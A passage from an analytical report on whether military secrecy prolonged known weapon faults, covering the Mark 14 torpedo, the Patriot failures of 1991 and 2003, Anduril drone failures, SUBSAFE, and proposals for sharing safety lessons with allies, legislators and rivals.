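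Christle's warning had little more effect. Betti heard it on 4 April 1990 but preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors, partly because he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Secrecy also contributed to that view, because it had kept Christle away from the programme until the previous week. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies announced that their costs would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

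Abba worked closely with Christle and later testified for the government against the contractors, so he is not a neutral witness, but the official inquiries support his main point. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the Navy and the Pentagon both found cases in which the A-12's special access status had hindered or blocked oversight. In one case, General Dynamics made visiting Pentagon cost analysts hand over their notes for a security review. One set went missing, and the company then decided that it had contained nothing classified.

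With routine access, Christle's office might have found the overrun a year earlier. In his reports, the Navy's programme manager had replaced his own analyst's estimate with a lower one. He could not have replaced a figure from outside the programme so easily, though Betti might still have ignored it.

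## Faults that stayed in service, and how far secrecy was to blame

No court could establish whether secrecy had kept useful lessons from the A-12's builders. Better records exist for some other weapons with faults that people knew about but did not fix in time. For each fault, it is worth asking who first knew of it, who needed to know, what kept the information from reaching them, and whether openness would have brought the fix sooner. Openness can mean telling only the crews, which would often have been enough.

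### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet deeper than its crew had set it. Its magnetic exploder, which should have set off the warhead as the torpedo passed under a steel hull, sometimes fired too early and sometimes not at all. Its contact exploder often failed on a direct hit. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Navy took 21 months to deal with all three.

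The faults made one another hard to detect. A torpedo that passes far below a ship is not a fair test of either exploder, so crews saw the full extent of the exploders' faults only after they had corrected the depth.

| Fault | Early warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ran too deep | Destroyers' practice torpedoes came up covered in mud, 1938 | Bureau of Ordnance told crews to allow for ten feet, 1 August 1942 |
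| Magnetic exploder unreliable | Torpedo station reported unexplained early explosions, 1939 | Pacific Fleet ordered crews to switch it off, 24 June 1943 |
| Contact exploder jammed | Torpedo station noticed friction on the firing pin, late 1930s | Lighter firing pin, after tests in August 1943 |

These dates come mainly from F.J. Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League and from *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons. The official history dates the order to switch off the magnetic exploder to July, but Milford gives 24 June, as does Cox (2017) in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*.

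Secrecy was tightest around the magnetic exploder. The Bureau started the project in 1922 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, under what the U.S. Naval Institute calls "a cloak of extreme secrecy". The Bureau feared that other navies would find countermeasures or redesign their hulls if they heard about the device. It hid the exploder from its own fleet too, and issued torpedoes with a dummy version that lacked the magnetic part. Even the people working on the exploder had only a vague idea of what they were making. Meanwhile, Britain, Germany and Italy all developed their own magnetic exploders.

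Newport tried the exploder against a real target only twice, in May 1926. According to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, one torpedo ran under an old submarine without sinking it and the other sank it. The Bureau held no more destructive tests of the exploder before the war, partly because a torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine.

Newport's engineers were the first to know that something was wrong, and in 1939 they reported that the exploder was firing early for reasons they could not explain. A visiting physicist and his assistants found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the station wasn't testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. That a newcomer so quickly found causes that had gone undiscovered in the 13 years of work closed to outsiders since the live tests is some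 of the best evidence that secrecy did harm.

The submarine crews needed to know about the exploder, and they could also have helped to test it. In peacetime practice they set torpedoes to pass under the target ship, to avoid damaging either, and a torpedo with a magnetic exploder is meant to run the same way. They would also have tried the exploder in different parts of the world, whereas Newport had done most of its tests at one magnetic latitude. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. A ship disturbs that part differently near the magnetic equator, where the earth's field lies flat, than off Rhode Island, where it points steeply downwards. If the Bureau had shared the exploder with the fleet in the 1930s, it would probably have learned about the fault years before the war.

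Secrecy explains less of what happened once the war began, because complaints then reached people who could act on them but did not believe them. The Bureau had started training selected officers in the summer of 1941, and submarines carried the exploder into combat. On the Sargo's first patrol, its captain switched off the magnetic part and got into considerable trouble for it. In January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to investigate complaints. A staff officer there recalled noticing and correcting a torpedo gyroscope that the team's expert had turned backwards during a drill, apparently to catch him out. The expert pointed out no faults in the crews' procedures, but his report blamed them anyway.

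The evidence was also confusing. Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Some captains had a reason to keep poor records. Cox writes that when their superiors refused to let them switch off the magnetic exploder, some did it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing so many torpedoes at each.

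The depth fault had an ordinary technical cause. The torpedo controlled its depth by measuring water pressure at its skin. Water flowing past the tail of a fast torpedo exerts less pressure than still water at the same depth, so the mechanism steered the torpedo too deep. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, in a spot where the reading was too low by almost the same amount, so the torpedo seemed to be running at the correct depth. Newport also used test heads that were lighter than real warheads, which hid more of the error.

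Tests in October 1941 suggested a depth error of four feet, but Newport did not tell the submarine commands at the time, and the Bureau informed the whole force only in late April 1942. In June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood's crews in Australia fired torpedoes at fishing nets to measure how deep the torpedoes ran, and found an error of about 11 feet. The Bureau criticised the method and accepted an error of ten feet only after the head of the Navy, Admiral Ernest King, intervened.

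The contact exploder had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3. The force of impact rises roughly with the square of the speed, and (46.3/33.5)² is about 1.9, so the exploder had to survive nearly twice the shock. A square hit bent the firing pin's guides, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only its first two salvoes produced explosions. Its captain saved a torpedo for inspection. Lockwood's staff then fired other torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, took apart one that had failed to explode, and designed a lighter pin.

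Outside engineers might have caught the depth and contact faults, since the physics of both was well known. Secrecy did not prevent the Bureau from consulting them. Milford points out that the Bureau brought in three companies to help develop its equally secret equipment for aiming naval guns. The Navy also showed its early radar to the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937. Newport, by contrast, had held a monopoly on torpedoes since 1923, and politicians who wanted to keep the jobs in New England probably encouraged its isolation.

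The Submarine Review defends the Bureau because it later produced much better exploders. That is fair for 1944 and 1945, but it does not excuse the first 18 months of the war. The official history is more critical. It calls security a "fetich" that hid defects from the people who had made the rules, and also blames unrealistic tests, misapplied economy and misplaced confidence. Its account seems about right. Secrecy probably kept the magnetic exploder's faults in place for years before the war, and overconfidence was mostly to blame after that.

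### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery should have shot it down but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a tiny error in how the battery's computer measured time.

The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, the digits of 0.1 go on forever, like those of one third in decimal. The computer could store only 24 bits, so it cut the number short.

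GAO's figures match those for a computer that kept 23 binary places. It would have stored 0.1 as 838,860/8,388,608 and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each tenth of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error would have grown to about 0.34 seconds.

After first detecting a missile, the Patriot's radar looked for it only inside a predicted area, called the range gate. The clock error moved this area away from the missile. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose track of a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%.

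| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns come from GAO. The last column scales up the Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours, since the shift grows in proportion to running time. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so its radar was searching far from the Scud's actual position.

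Israeli forces, who had attached data recorders to their Patriots, noticed the problem first. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army's Patriot office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials there thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long, but they confirmed the error and had corrected software ready by 16 February.

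On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that new software was on its way. It did not say how long was too long. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They could have calculated it by simple proportion, since a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero. The battery at Dhahran must have last restarted at about the date of the warning. The new software arrived there on 26 February, the day after the attack.

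Secrecy does not seem to have blocked the flow of information in this case. The data passed from one country's forces to another's, and the warning went out to the users who needed it. GAO reports no difficulty with classification. Officials attributed the late software to the time it took to arrange wartime transport. Publicizing the fault would have helped little and might have shown Iraq when a battery was most vulnerable. Telling the crews to restart the system every few hours would very probably have prevented this failure, although a working Patriot might still have missed the Scud.

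### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the Iraq war twelve years later, the Patriot had the opposite problem and engaged friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

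About 14 months after the Tornado's loss, the Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The ministry's *Military aircraft accident summary* explains that such summaries go to Parliament and are written for non-specialists. According to a minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the immediate cause was that the Patriot crew, following its rules for self-defence, mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system had misclassified the plane because its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

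The inquiry also criticised the British side. The Tornado carried equipment that should have answered coded radio signals and identified it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the other contributory factors, including Patriot crew training, the routing of aircraft, and the battery's "autonomous" operation. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from other units, not that the machine was acting without its crew. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes one fix, a new identification system for all Tornados.

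The main American findings came later and dealt with the Patriot in general. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that the fault had already appeared in training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, adds that operational testers had found before the war that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army had neither corrected this fault nor covered it in operators' training.

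An engineer could use the British account to learn what went wrong that night, including what failed on the aircraft. The American account is more damaging because it shows that people had known about the weakness beforehand.

The Patriot case comes close to supporting the strong form of the claim about secrecy, because testers had recorded the fault and the crews who later ran the system could have used the record. But there is little sign that a secrecy rule kept it from them. The Army had the test results and could have used them in its own training. Pilots also knew about the fault, because Patriots kept locking on to their aircraft. The fault remained because nobody with enough authority made repairing it a priority.

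Openness might still have helped by creating outside pressure. If a public test report had described the risk, Britain could have asked for stricter firing rules before sending aircraft past the batteries. It is unclear whether the Royal Air Force, whose crews had the most to lose from a fault in an ally's weapon, knew about the test result.

The three events had partly different causes. In the F/A-18's case, nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft apparently produced false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. That problem played no part in the Tornado's loss, so narrowing the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile might not have saved the Navy pilot.

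### Anduril's drones and the Navy's boats

The failures of 2025 are much less well documented. In late November, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported on failures of equipment made by Anduril, and the OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* gathers news coverage of them. Two of the company's Altius drones crashed in American tests, an anti-drone system started a fire, and drone boats stopped responding to commands during a Navy exercise. In Ukraine, some of the company's drones were vulnerable to electronic warfare, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them.

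The people running the tests and the troops in Ukraine presumably knew about the faults first. Some of them reported the faults in writing, as the four sailors did when they warned that Anduril's boat software could get someone killed. But outsiders relied on the press, as they had after the towboat capsized that June. Taiwan's armed forces had an obvious interest in the crashes, having taken delivery of Altius drones in August. The American or Taiwanese military may have known about the crashes through official channels. Taiwan continued with its purchases after the news came out, which could mean that it already knew or that it did not consider the crashes serious.

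Anduril replied that failures are part of developing a weapon, and that tests exist to produce them. This is a good defence of failures in testing. A company that never crashed a drone in testing would probably be flying too cautiously to learn much, and the Mark 14 shows what can happen when a navy is afraid to break its torpedoes. But the argument doesn't cover the failures in Ukraine, where soldiers were depending on the drones. It also holds only if somebody finds the cause, changes the design and checks that the change worked.

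There is little public evidence about whether faults were fixed. After the towboat accident, the Navy's programme made two documented fixes, adding a button and a clearer display. The coverage gathered by the OECD does not show what Anduril changed after each of its failures, or whether the same failure happened again. An outsider cannot tell whether the company fixed everything or nothing, and a buyer would have to ask for the repair records.

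The press coverage is also a poor basis for counting failures. The OECD's software labelled one copy of the Reuters story a hazard, meaning that harm could have resulted, and another copy an incident, meaning that harm did result. A count of incidents would therefore depend on which newspaper's copy the software had processed.

### Ding's rival explanation

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, in the way armed forces buy software. This explanation doesn't depend on secrecy. The Pentagon has usually followed a waterfall model. Officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it try it only near the end, when it is too expensive to change much.

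Ding describes three ways in which this leads to accidents:

- Developers produce confusing displays and controls because they don't know how people will use them.
- They miss hazards that users would have foreseen. At Dhahran, for example, nobody had planned for crews who kept the computer running for days.
- When users do find a fault, the design is already too settled for anyone to repair it cheaply.

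Ding contrasts this with two older theories. According to one, accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and so tightly connected that small errors spread quickly. According to the other, a well-run organisation can avoid them through experience, training and a willingness to learn. He thinks both start too late, because they mostly cover what happens after a system enters service.

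| Case | What happened | What users could have told the developers |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Crew thought a climbing airliner was descending to attack, and shot it down, killing 290 | They needed a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Patriot, 2003 | Batteries engaged friendly aircraft | They had too little time and information to correct the machine |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Crew lost track of who was steering and hit a tanker, killing ten sailors | They preferred physical controls to touch screens |
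| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Flight-planning software faltered under the load but recovered | Users did tell them, and engineers made repairs within 12 hours |

Ding uses process tracing, which means following the causes of an event backwards and checking which theory best predicts the evidence. He looks for evidence that only his theory would predict, such as a known fault that stayed in place because of how the military had bought the software. He deliberately chose accidents that other scholars use to illustrate the older theories, which makes the test harder for his own. He also interviewed people who had built or tested the systems.

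Matt Jaffe was an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for the Vincennes's combat system. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier combat systems, and in the 1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, partly because the screen had little room and the Navy hadn't asked for it. Without the indicator, operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

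This evidence is detailed and persuasive about individual accidents, but weaker about what causes accidents in general. The waterfall model was the Pentagon's normal practice, so most of its safe systems were presumably built that way too. If 95% of military software was built with the waterfall model and the method had no effect on safety, the chance that three accidents picked at random all involved waterfall software would still be 0.95³, or 86%. To show that the method raises the risk, Ding would need to compare accident rates for systems built in different ways.

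Ding uses the Kabul case to provide some contrast. The Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, had developed the planning tool in short cycles with frequent advice from users, and the tool helped the military fly out more than 120,000 people. But Ding acknowledges that this was one operation lasting 17 days, and that a failure would have had different consequences from firing a missile at the wrong aircraft.

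### Procurement or secrecy?

Ding compares his theory with two others about complexity and organisation, and does not test secrecy as a separate cause. But in several of his cases, people inside the military already had the right knowledge. The Navy had its own experts on designing controls for people, but did not consult them about the McCain's steering. An Army psychologist, John Hawley, found in user tests that an early Patriot control panel was dangerously easy to set off by accident. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money. Sharing more information with insiders would not have changed much if their own organisations were ignoring them.

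Other failures that might be blamed on secrecy also have better explanations. Boeing concealed information about the 737 MAX without relying on classification. Osprey crews missed warnings mainly because nobody was clearly responsible for sending them. Watchkeeper drones kept crashing after Britain had published two inquiries.

But secrecy can be one cause of the procurement problem that Ding's theory describes, in which developers and users cannot talk to each other early enough. Secrecy kept them apart with the Mark 14, whose future users did not know that the magnetic exploder existed. It could do the same with a model like Claude Gov, whose developer cannot see how people use it. A military that adopted short development cycles but withheld users' data from developers would lose much of the benefit.

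Reluctance to admit failure can also shape the tests. Ding cites a Newsweek investigation which found that the Navy feared Congress would stop paying for the Vincennes's combat system if it failed in sea trials. GAO found that crews in these trials could often guess when and where the mock attacks would come. If officials make a test easy because they fear the result, it may produce no embarrassing report to classify.

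Official inquiries can have similar omissions. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding suggests that the officers who sit on such boards prefer not to implicate senior officials who buy weapons. A developer who read the report would have learned little about how to design a better display.

In the cases with good records, secrecy was seldom the main reason a fault stayed in service. It did serious harm to the Mark 14 before the war, seems to have played little part at Dhahran, and was at most a background factor in the Patriot shootings of 2003. The Anduril failures are too poorly documented to count as evidence either way.

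### The failures nobody has heard of

This tally probably understates the harm secrecy does. It includes a failure only if the public has heard about it and someone has been able to study its causes. Secrecy prevents both, so the tally is most likely to miss the failures for which secrecy is most to blame.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose military systems have 200 long-lasting faults. Secrecy is the main reason 100 of them lasted, and haste, cost or carelessness is the main reason for the other 100. If the public eventually learns about 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, it will know of 55 faults, only five of which lasted mainly because of secrecy. A careful researcher who studied all 55 would attribute about 9% of lasting faults mainly to secrecy, when the true figure is 50%.

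Some biases can exaggerate the harm done by secrecy. Reporters are drawn to stories about a cover-up, and anyone looking for cases of harmful secrecy will soon find the Mark 14, because it is notorious. Officials may also prefer to blame security rules for their own mistakes. But these biases affect only the cases that come to light, and they cannot make up for the ones that never do. The effect of the missing cases is probably larger, but nobody without access to the secret files can measure it.

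Dramatic failures, such as the capsizing of the towboat, are also more likely to become public. Every fatal case here involved casualties that the armed forces could not easily hide, such as soldiers in a barracks or an ally's aircrew.

Declassification eventually corrects some of this. The Submarine Review's article relies on torpedo files that the government declassified only in December 1996, more than 50 years after the Navy had fixed the Mark 14. The Air Force took about as long to release its report on the B-29 crash in Georgia. Of the cases compared here, the Mark 14 has the oldest files and the clearest evidence that secrecy prolonged a fault. That may be a coincidence, since it is only one case and a famous one, but it is also what one would expect if evidence against secrecy usually takes decades to come out.

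An inspector with access to every compartment could get an answer sooner by picking a few hundred old fault reports at random, counting how many of those faults later turned up in another programme, and checking in each case whether the people running the later programme had been allowed to read the original report.

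## Sharing lessons without exposing weaknesses

Such an inspector could count old failures without publishing them. Preventing new failures in secret is harder, because the people who run similar systems need to hear what went wrong, and each additional person told gives an enemy another chance to find out.

### When a published fault helps an enemy

Suppose a navy guards its harbours with crewless patrol boats whose cameras lose sight of small craft against a low sun. If the navy publishes this fault, an enemy can attack from the east at dawn the next day. The navy may need months to fix it, because its engineers have to collect new images, retrain the model and check that it has not become worse at something else. One report could also expose every other system that uses the same model.

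*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) warns that openness about how military AI works can also show attackers how to poison its data or interfere with it. Arms control has a similar problem. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that the openness a state needs to prove it is keeping an agreement may reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a better argument for secrecy than the risk that an enemy will combine scattered facts from old test reports, because a fresh report of an unrepaired fault is useful to an enemy on its own.

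Most of the danger of publishing a fault ends once the boats have the fix. If new software takes 90 days to reach every boat, and an enemy who reads about the fault needs 30 days to prepare an attack, publishing at once leaves some boats exposed for 60 days. If the navy waits until day 60 to publish, the enemy will not be ready until the last boat has been fixed. An attack out of the sun needs almost no preparation, so the navy should wait the full 90 days before publishing that fault.

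Secrecy about a fault also protects less when the enemy already knows about it. In 1943 the Tinosa hit a tanker with one dud torpedo after another, and the tanker's crew almost certainly noticed. Whoever was jamming Anduril's drones in Ukraine could probably see that the jamming worked. A detailed report might still help such an enemy by explaining the cause, but secrecy mainly hides the fault from the weapon's other users.

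Some faults are of little use to an enemy. The towboat off California capsized because someone on the dock sent the wrong command. An enemy who read about the accident could not repeat it without getting into the Navy's control system.

### What an operator needs and what an attacker needs

Operators of similar systems need to know whether their own could have the same fault, how to recognise it and what to do about it. An attacker needs to know where the affected system is, how to trigger the fault and whether it has been fixed. Both groups want to know what triggers the fault, so that detail is the hardest to share safely.

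Here is an invented report on the patrol boats:

> At 06:40 on 14 March, boat 7 was guarding the eastern entrance to the base when an inflatable approached from the direction of the sun. The camera software, version 4.2, lost track of the inflatable for 19 seconds. The radar still detected it, but the software ignored the radar whenever it disagreed with the camera. An operator took over and avoided a collision by 40 metres. Few of the software's training images showed a low sun. Version 4.3 keeps tracking an object as long as either sensor detects it. Half the boats do not have this version yet.

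| Detail | Use to other operators | Use to an attacker | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, date and boat number | Almost none | High | Investigators |
| Low sun and the 19-second gap | High if they run the same software | Very high | Users of the same software |
| Half the boats lack the fix | High if they run the same software | High | Users of the same software |
| Camera overruled radar | High | Some | Everyone, in general terms |
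| Gap in the training images | High | Some | Everyone, without naming the gap |
| How to test for the fault | High | Low | Everyone |

The sanitised lesson might read:

> A crewless vehicle stopped tracking an object because one sensor lost it, although another still detected it. Software that combines data from several sensors should keep tracking until all of them have lost the object, or alert an operator when they disagree. Testers can check for this fault by disabling each sensor in turn while an object approaches. They should also check that the training images cover all the light and weather in which the vehicle will work.

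A company building self-driving trucks could act on this lesson, and an attacker would learn little from it beyond the fairly obvious idea of blinding a camera. But it is too vague for the crews of the other patrol boats, who need to know before the next sunrise that they should put an operator on watch.

Before releasing a lesson, the navy could ask an engineer from another programme to design a test from the text alone, and ask a red team to use the same text to defeat a patrol boat. If the engineer fails, the lesson is too vague, and if the red team succeeds, it is too detailed. For some faults, no wording would meet both conditions. For example, a useful warning about paint that disguises a tank has to describe the pattern, which could help an adversary copy it.

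### The submarine safety programme

The US submarine force keeps a great deal secret, yet it has one of the best safety records in the armed forces. Its safety programme, SUBSAFE, began after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave a House committee the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking of the submarine Thresher. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that this did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been substandard. The Navy believes that at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked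 the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

The shipyard therefore had evidence of the fault before Thresher sailed, and secrecy does not seem to have been what kept people from acting on it. The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. Several of its rules make it hard to ignore a fault:

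- The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot certify a submarine alone. A separate technical authority and a separate safety office must agree, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.
- Every piece of work must leave a signed record. Without one there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".
- Auditors inspect the submarines and also the organisations that work on them, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.
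- The official who certifies the submarine must hear and discuss any dissent.

The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. They can go back as far as the quarry a metal came from, according to *USS Thresher* (2023) by NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme. *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, a set of Navy slides by Duryea, gives reasons for so much checking, including cost and schedule pressure and the fact that an honest mistake can be as deadly as malpractice.

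Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 60 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which the SUBSAFE programme had not certified. Some of the improvement must come from better technology. But even if technology alone had cut the rate to a quarter, the expected number of losses in those 60 years would have been five, and the chance of one or none only about 4%. This is a rough check, because the size of the fleet also changed, but it suggests that SUBSAFE caused much of the improvement.

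In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review group found that people in the SUBSAFE programme had grown complacent after years of success and were starting to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. Admiral Sullivan described this decline and the programme's methods in public without saying how deep the submarines can dive. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia named SUBSAFE as one of three programmes that NASA could copy.

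This is strong evidence that a military can learn in secret, but the programme did not develop in complete secrecy. The Navy could not hide 129 deaths, and it had to testify to Congress about Thresher on four days in 1963 and 1964. A special access programme that loses a drone may face no such pressure.

### What carries over to AI

The division of authority is easy to apply to AI systems. A commander who wants a system within 30 days should not be the only one to decide whether it is ready, and the safety office needs the power to stop the system as well as comment on it. The Navy's control of repairs is also worth copying. Anyone who opens a certified part of a submarine must record the work and restore the part to its certified condition. An armed force could treat each new version of an AI model, or each connection to a new sensor, the same way.

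The standard of evidence is much harder to copy. An inspector can compare a brazed joint with a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a truck. The inspector would have to rely on testing the model, which might still fail on an image unlike any in the tests. Tracing training data to its source would be the equivalent of tracing metal to where it was mined, and the Pentagon may not be able to do this for a model it buys from a company.

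Sea pressure is also predictable, whereas an enemy looks for conditions that the testers missed. Submarines last for decades, so the Navy can spend months certifying one, while a model may be obsolete by the time such a review ends. Submarine designers and senior managers routinely go along on sea trials, so their lives depend on the work, but nobody rides in a drone to test it.

### Who learns what

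SUBSAFE mainly spreads lessons among people who build and run American submarines. Other designs reach other readers.

| Design | Who learns | What they learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared independent investigator | Programmes with similar systems | The cause and the fix | Programme managers may refuse access |
| Tiered publication | Users of the same system, then other programmes, then the public | Less detail at each step outwards | Officials may never reach the last step |
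| Notice to legislators | A few members and their cleared staff | What the government authorised or what went wrong | The government may avoid triggering the duty |
| Exchange among allies | Forces with the same equipment | Symptoms, workarounds and fixes | An ally may leak |
| Exchange between rivals | The other side's commanders | Where systems operate, and that an incident was an accident | Either side may lie |

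An investigator with security clearance is most useful to the people who can repair a weapon. The investigator should work outside the programme, so that its manager cannot soften the findings, but needs access to every compartment with similar systems to get the full benefit of pooling their records. This arrangement does not help civilian companies or the public.

Tiered publication can share a lesson with different audiences in stages. With the patrol boats, the navy would immediately send the full warning to every crew, share a sanitised lesson with other programmes and civilian firms within weeks, and publish a technical account once the last boat had its new software. The timing of the public account would then depend on the repair rather than on a classification term that may run for ten years. To prevent indefinite delay, the rule could require publication by a set date unless someone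 gave written reasons for postponing it and set a new date.

### Notice to legislators

Legislators can ask why faulty software has not been repaired. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes giving governments 72 hours after authorising an autonomous cyber weapon to notify a legislative committee that has access to secrets. The duty would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a person's approval and could affect civilian infrastructure.

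The notice would confirm that officials had carried out the required reviews and would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, but it would leave out the secret evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in private, on the theory that writing a hollow summary is easier than keeping up a false story under questioning. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this theory in secret oversight.

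Malik and colleagues looked at oversight bodies in six countries and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The exception is the US intelligence committees, and only for operations conducted under intelligence law rather than military command. Britain's committee can consider a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of an ongoing one. Australia's cannot review particular operations at all. Malik and colleagues think these limits come from a bargain that let legislators see classified material as long as they did not second-guess operations under way.

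American law is oddly uneven about how soon the military must report its operations to Congress. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 48 hours about an operation to kill or capture a particular person, but it can report a quarter's cyber operations in one briefing.

Malik and colleagues take Canada as their model for reform. A Canadian minister can block the review of an ongoing operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation ends. They would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record within 72 hours, even if the committee must wait to examine it.

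They admit that their proposal has a weakness. As first described, the duty to notify applies only after the government has established internally who bears command responsibility for the system, so a government that never makes this finding never has to notify anyone. They therefore attach the duty to the authorisation, which must come before the weapon can be used.

The proposal covers decisions to use a weapon, not failures, so Congress would not have learned about a faulty patrol boat through it. But failures can also go unreported when there is a duty to report them. If officers must report only "AI incidents", as in the House plan for the Pentagon, a commander can blame a crash on the weather and report nothing. It would be safer to require a report after events that other people can see, such as a crash, an emergency takeover by an operator or a strike on the wrong building, and let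 the investigator determine the cause.

### Exchange among allies

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military understand its own systems, from external transparency towards outsiders. Governments have mostly promised the internal kind. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, for example, asks states to make their methods transparent to their own defence personnel. A group led by Canada and Portugal is working on accountability and transparency among the states that endorsed the declaration.

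Marijan thinks states might share more with close allies, though she is unsure how willing they are. She does not expect outside bodies to evaluate military AI in the near future. Her realistic goal is "translucency", which gives outsiders a partial view of the systems that matter most for international security.

A reconnaissance system that works in Ukraine may fail in a desert, so she argues for testing it again before anyone uses it there. This suggests that an army could usefully tell its allies where it had tested a system and in what conditions the system became unreliable, without handing over the model. The information would help most when the army and its allies had bought the same product. But an enemy who obtained it could use it to work out how to attack the system.

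### Between rivals

Rivals have little reason to help each other build better weapons, but they share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre therefore suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, arranged ways to communicate about naval movements and agreed to consult regularly.

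The new agreement would set similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft. States could tell each other when they planned to send such systems into disputed areas, and their officers could ask questions afterwards, perhaps over a hotline. Neither side would have to reveal code, because the other could see whether a drone kept its distance.

The 1972 agreement leaves a gap that the new one could fill. In March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed and collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, the fighter's behaviour, which included dumping fuel, would have broken the agreement if the drone had had a crew.

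#### Why a state might lie

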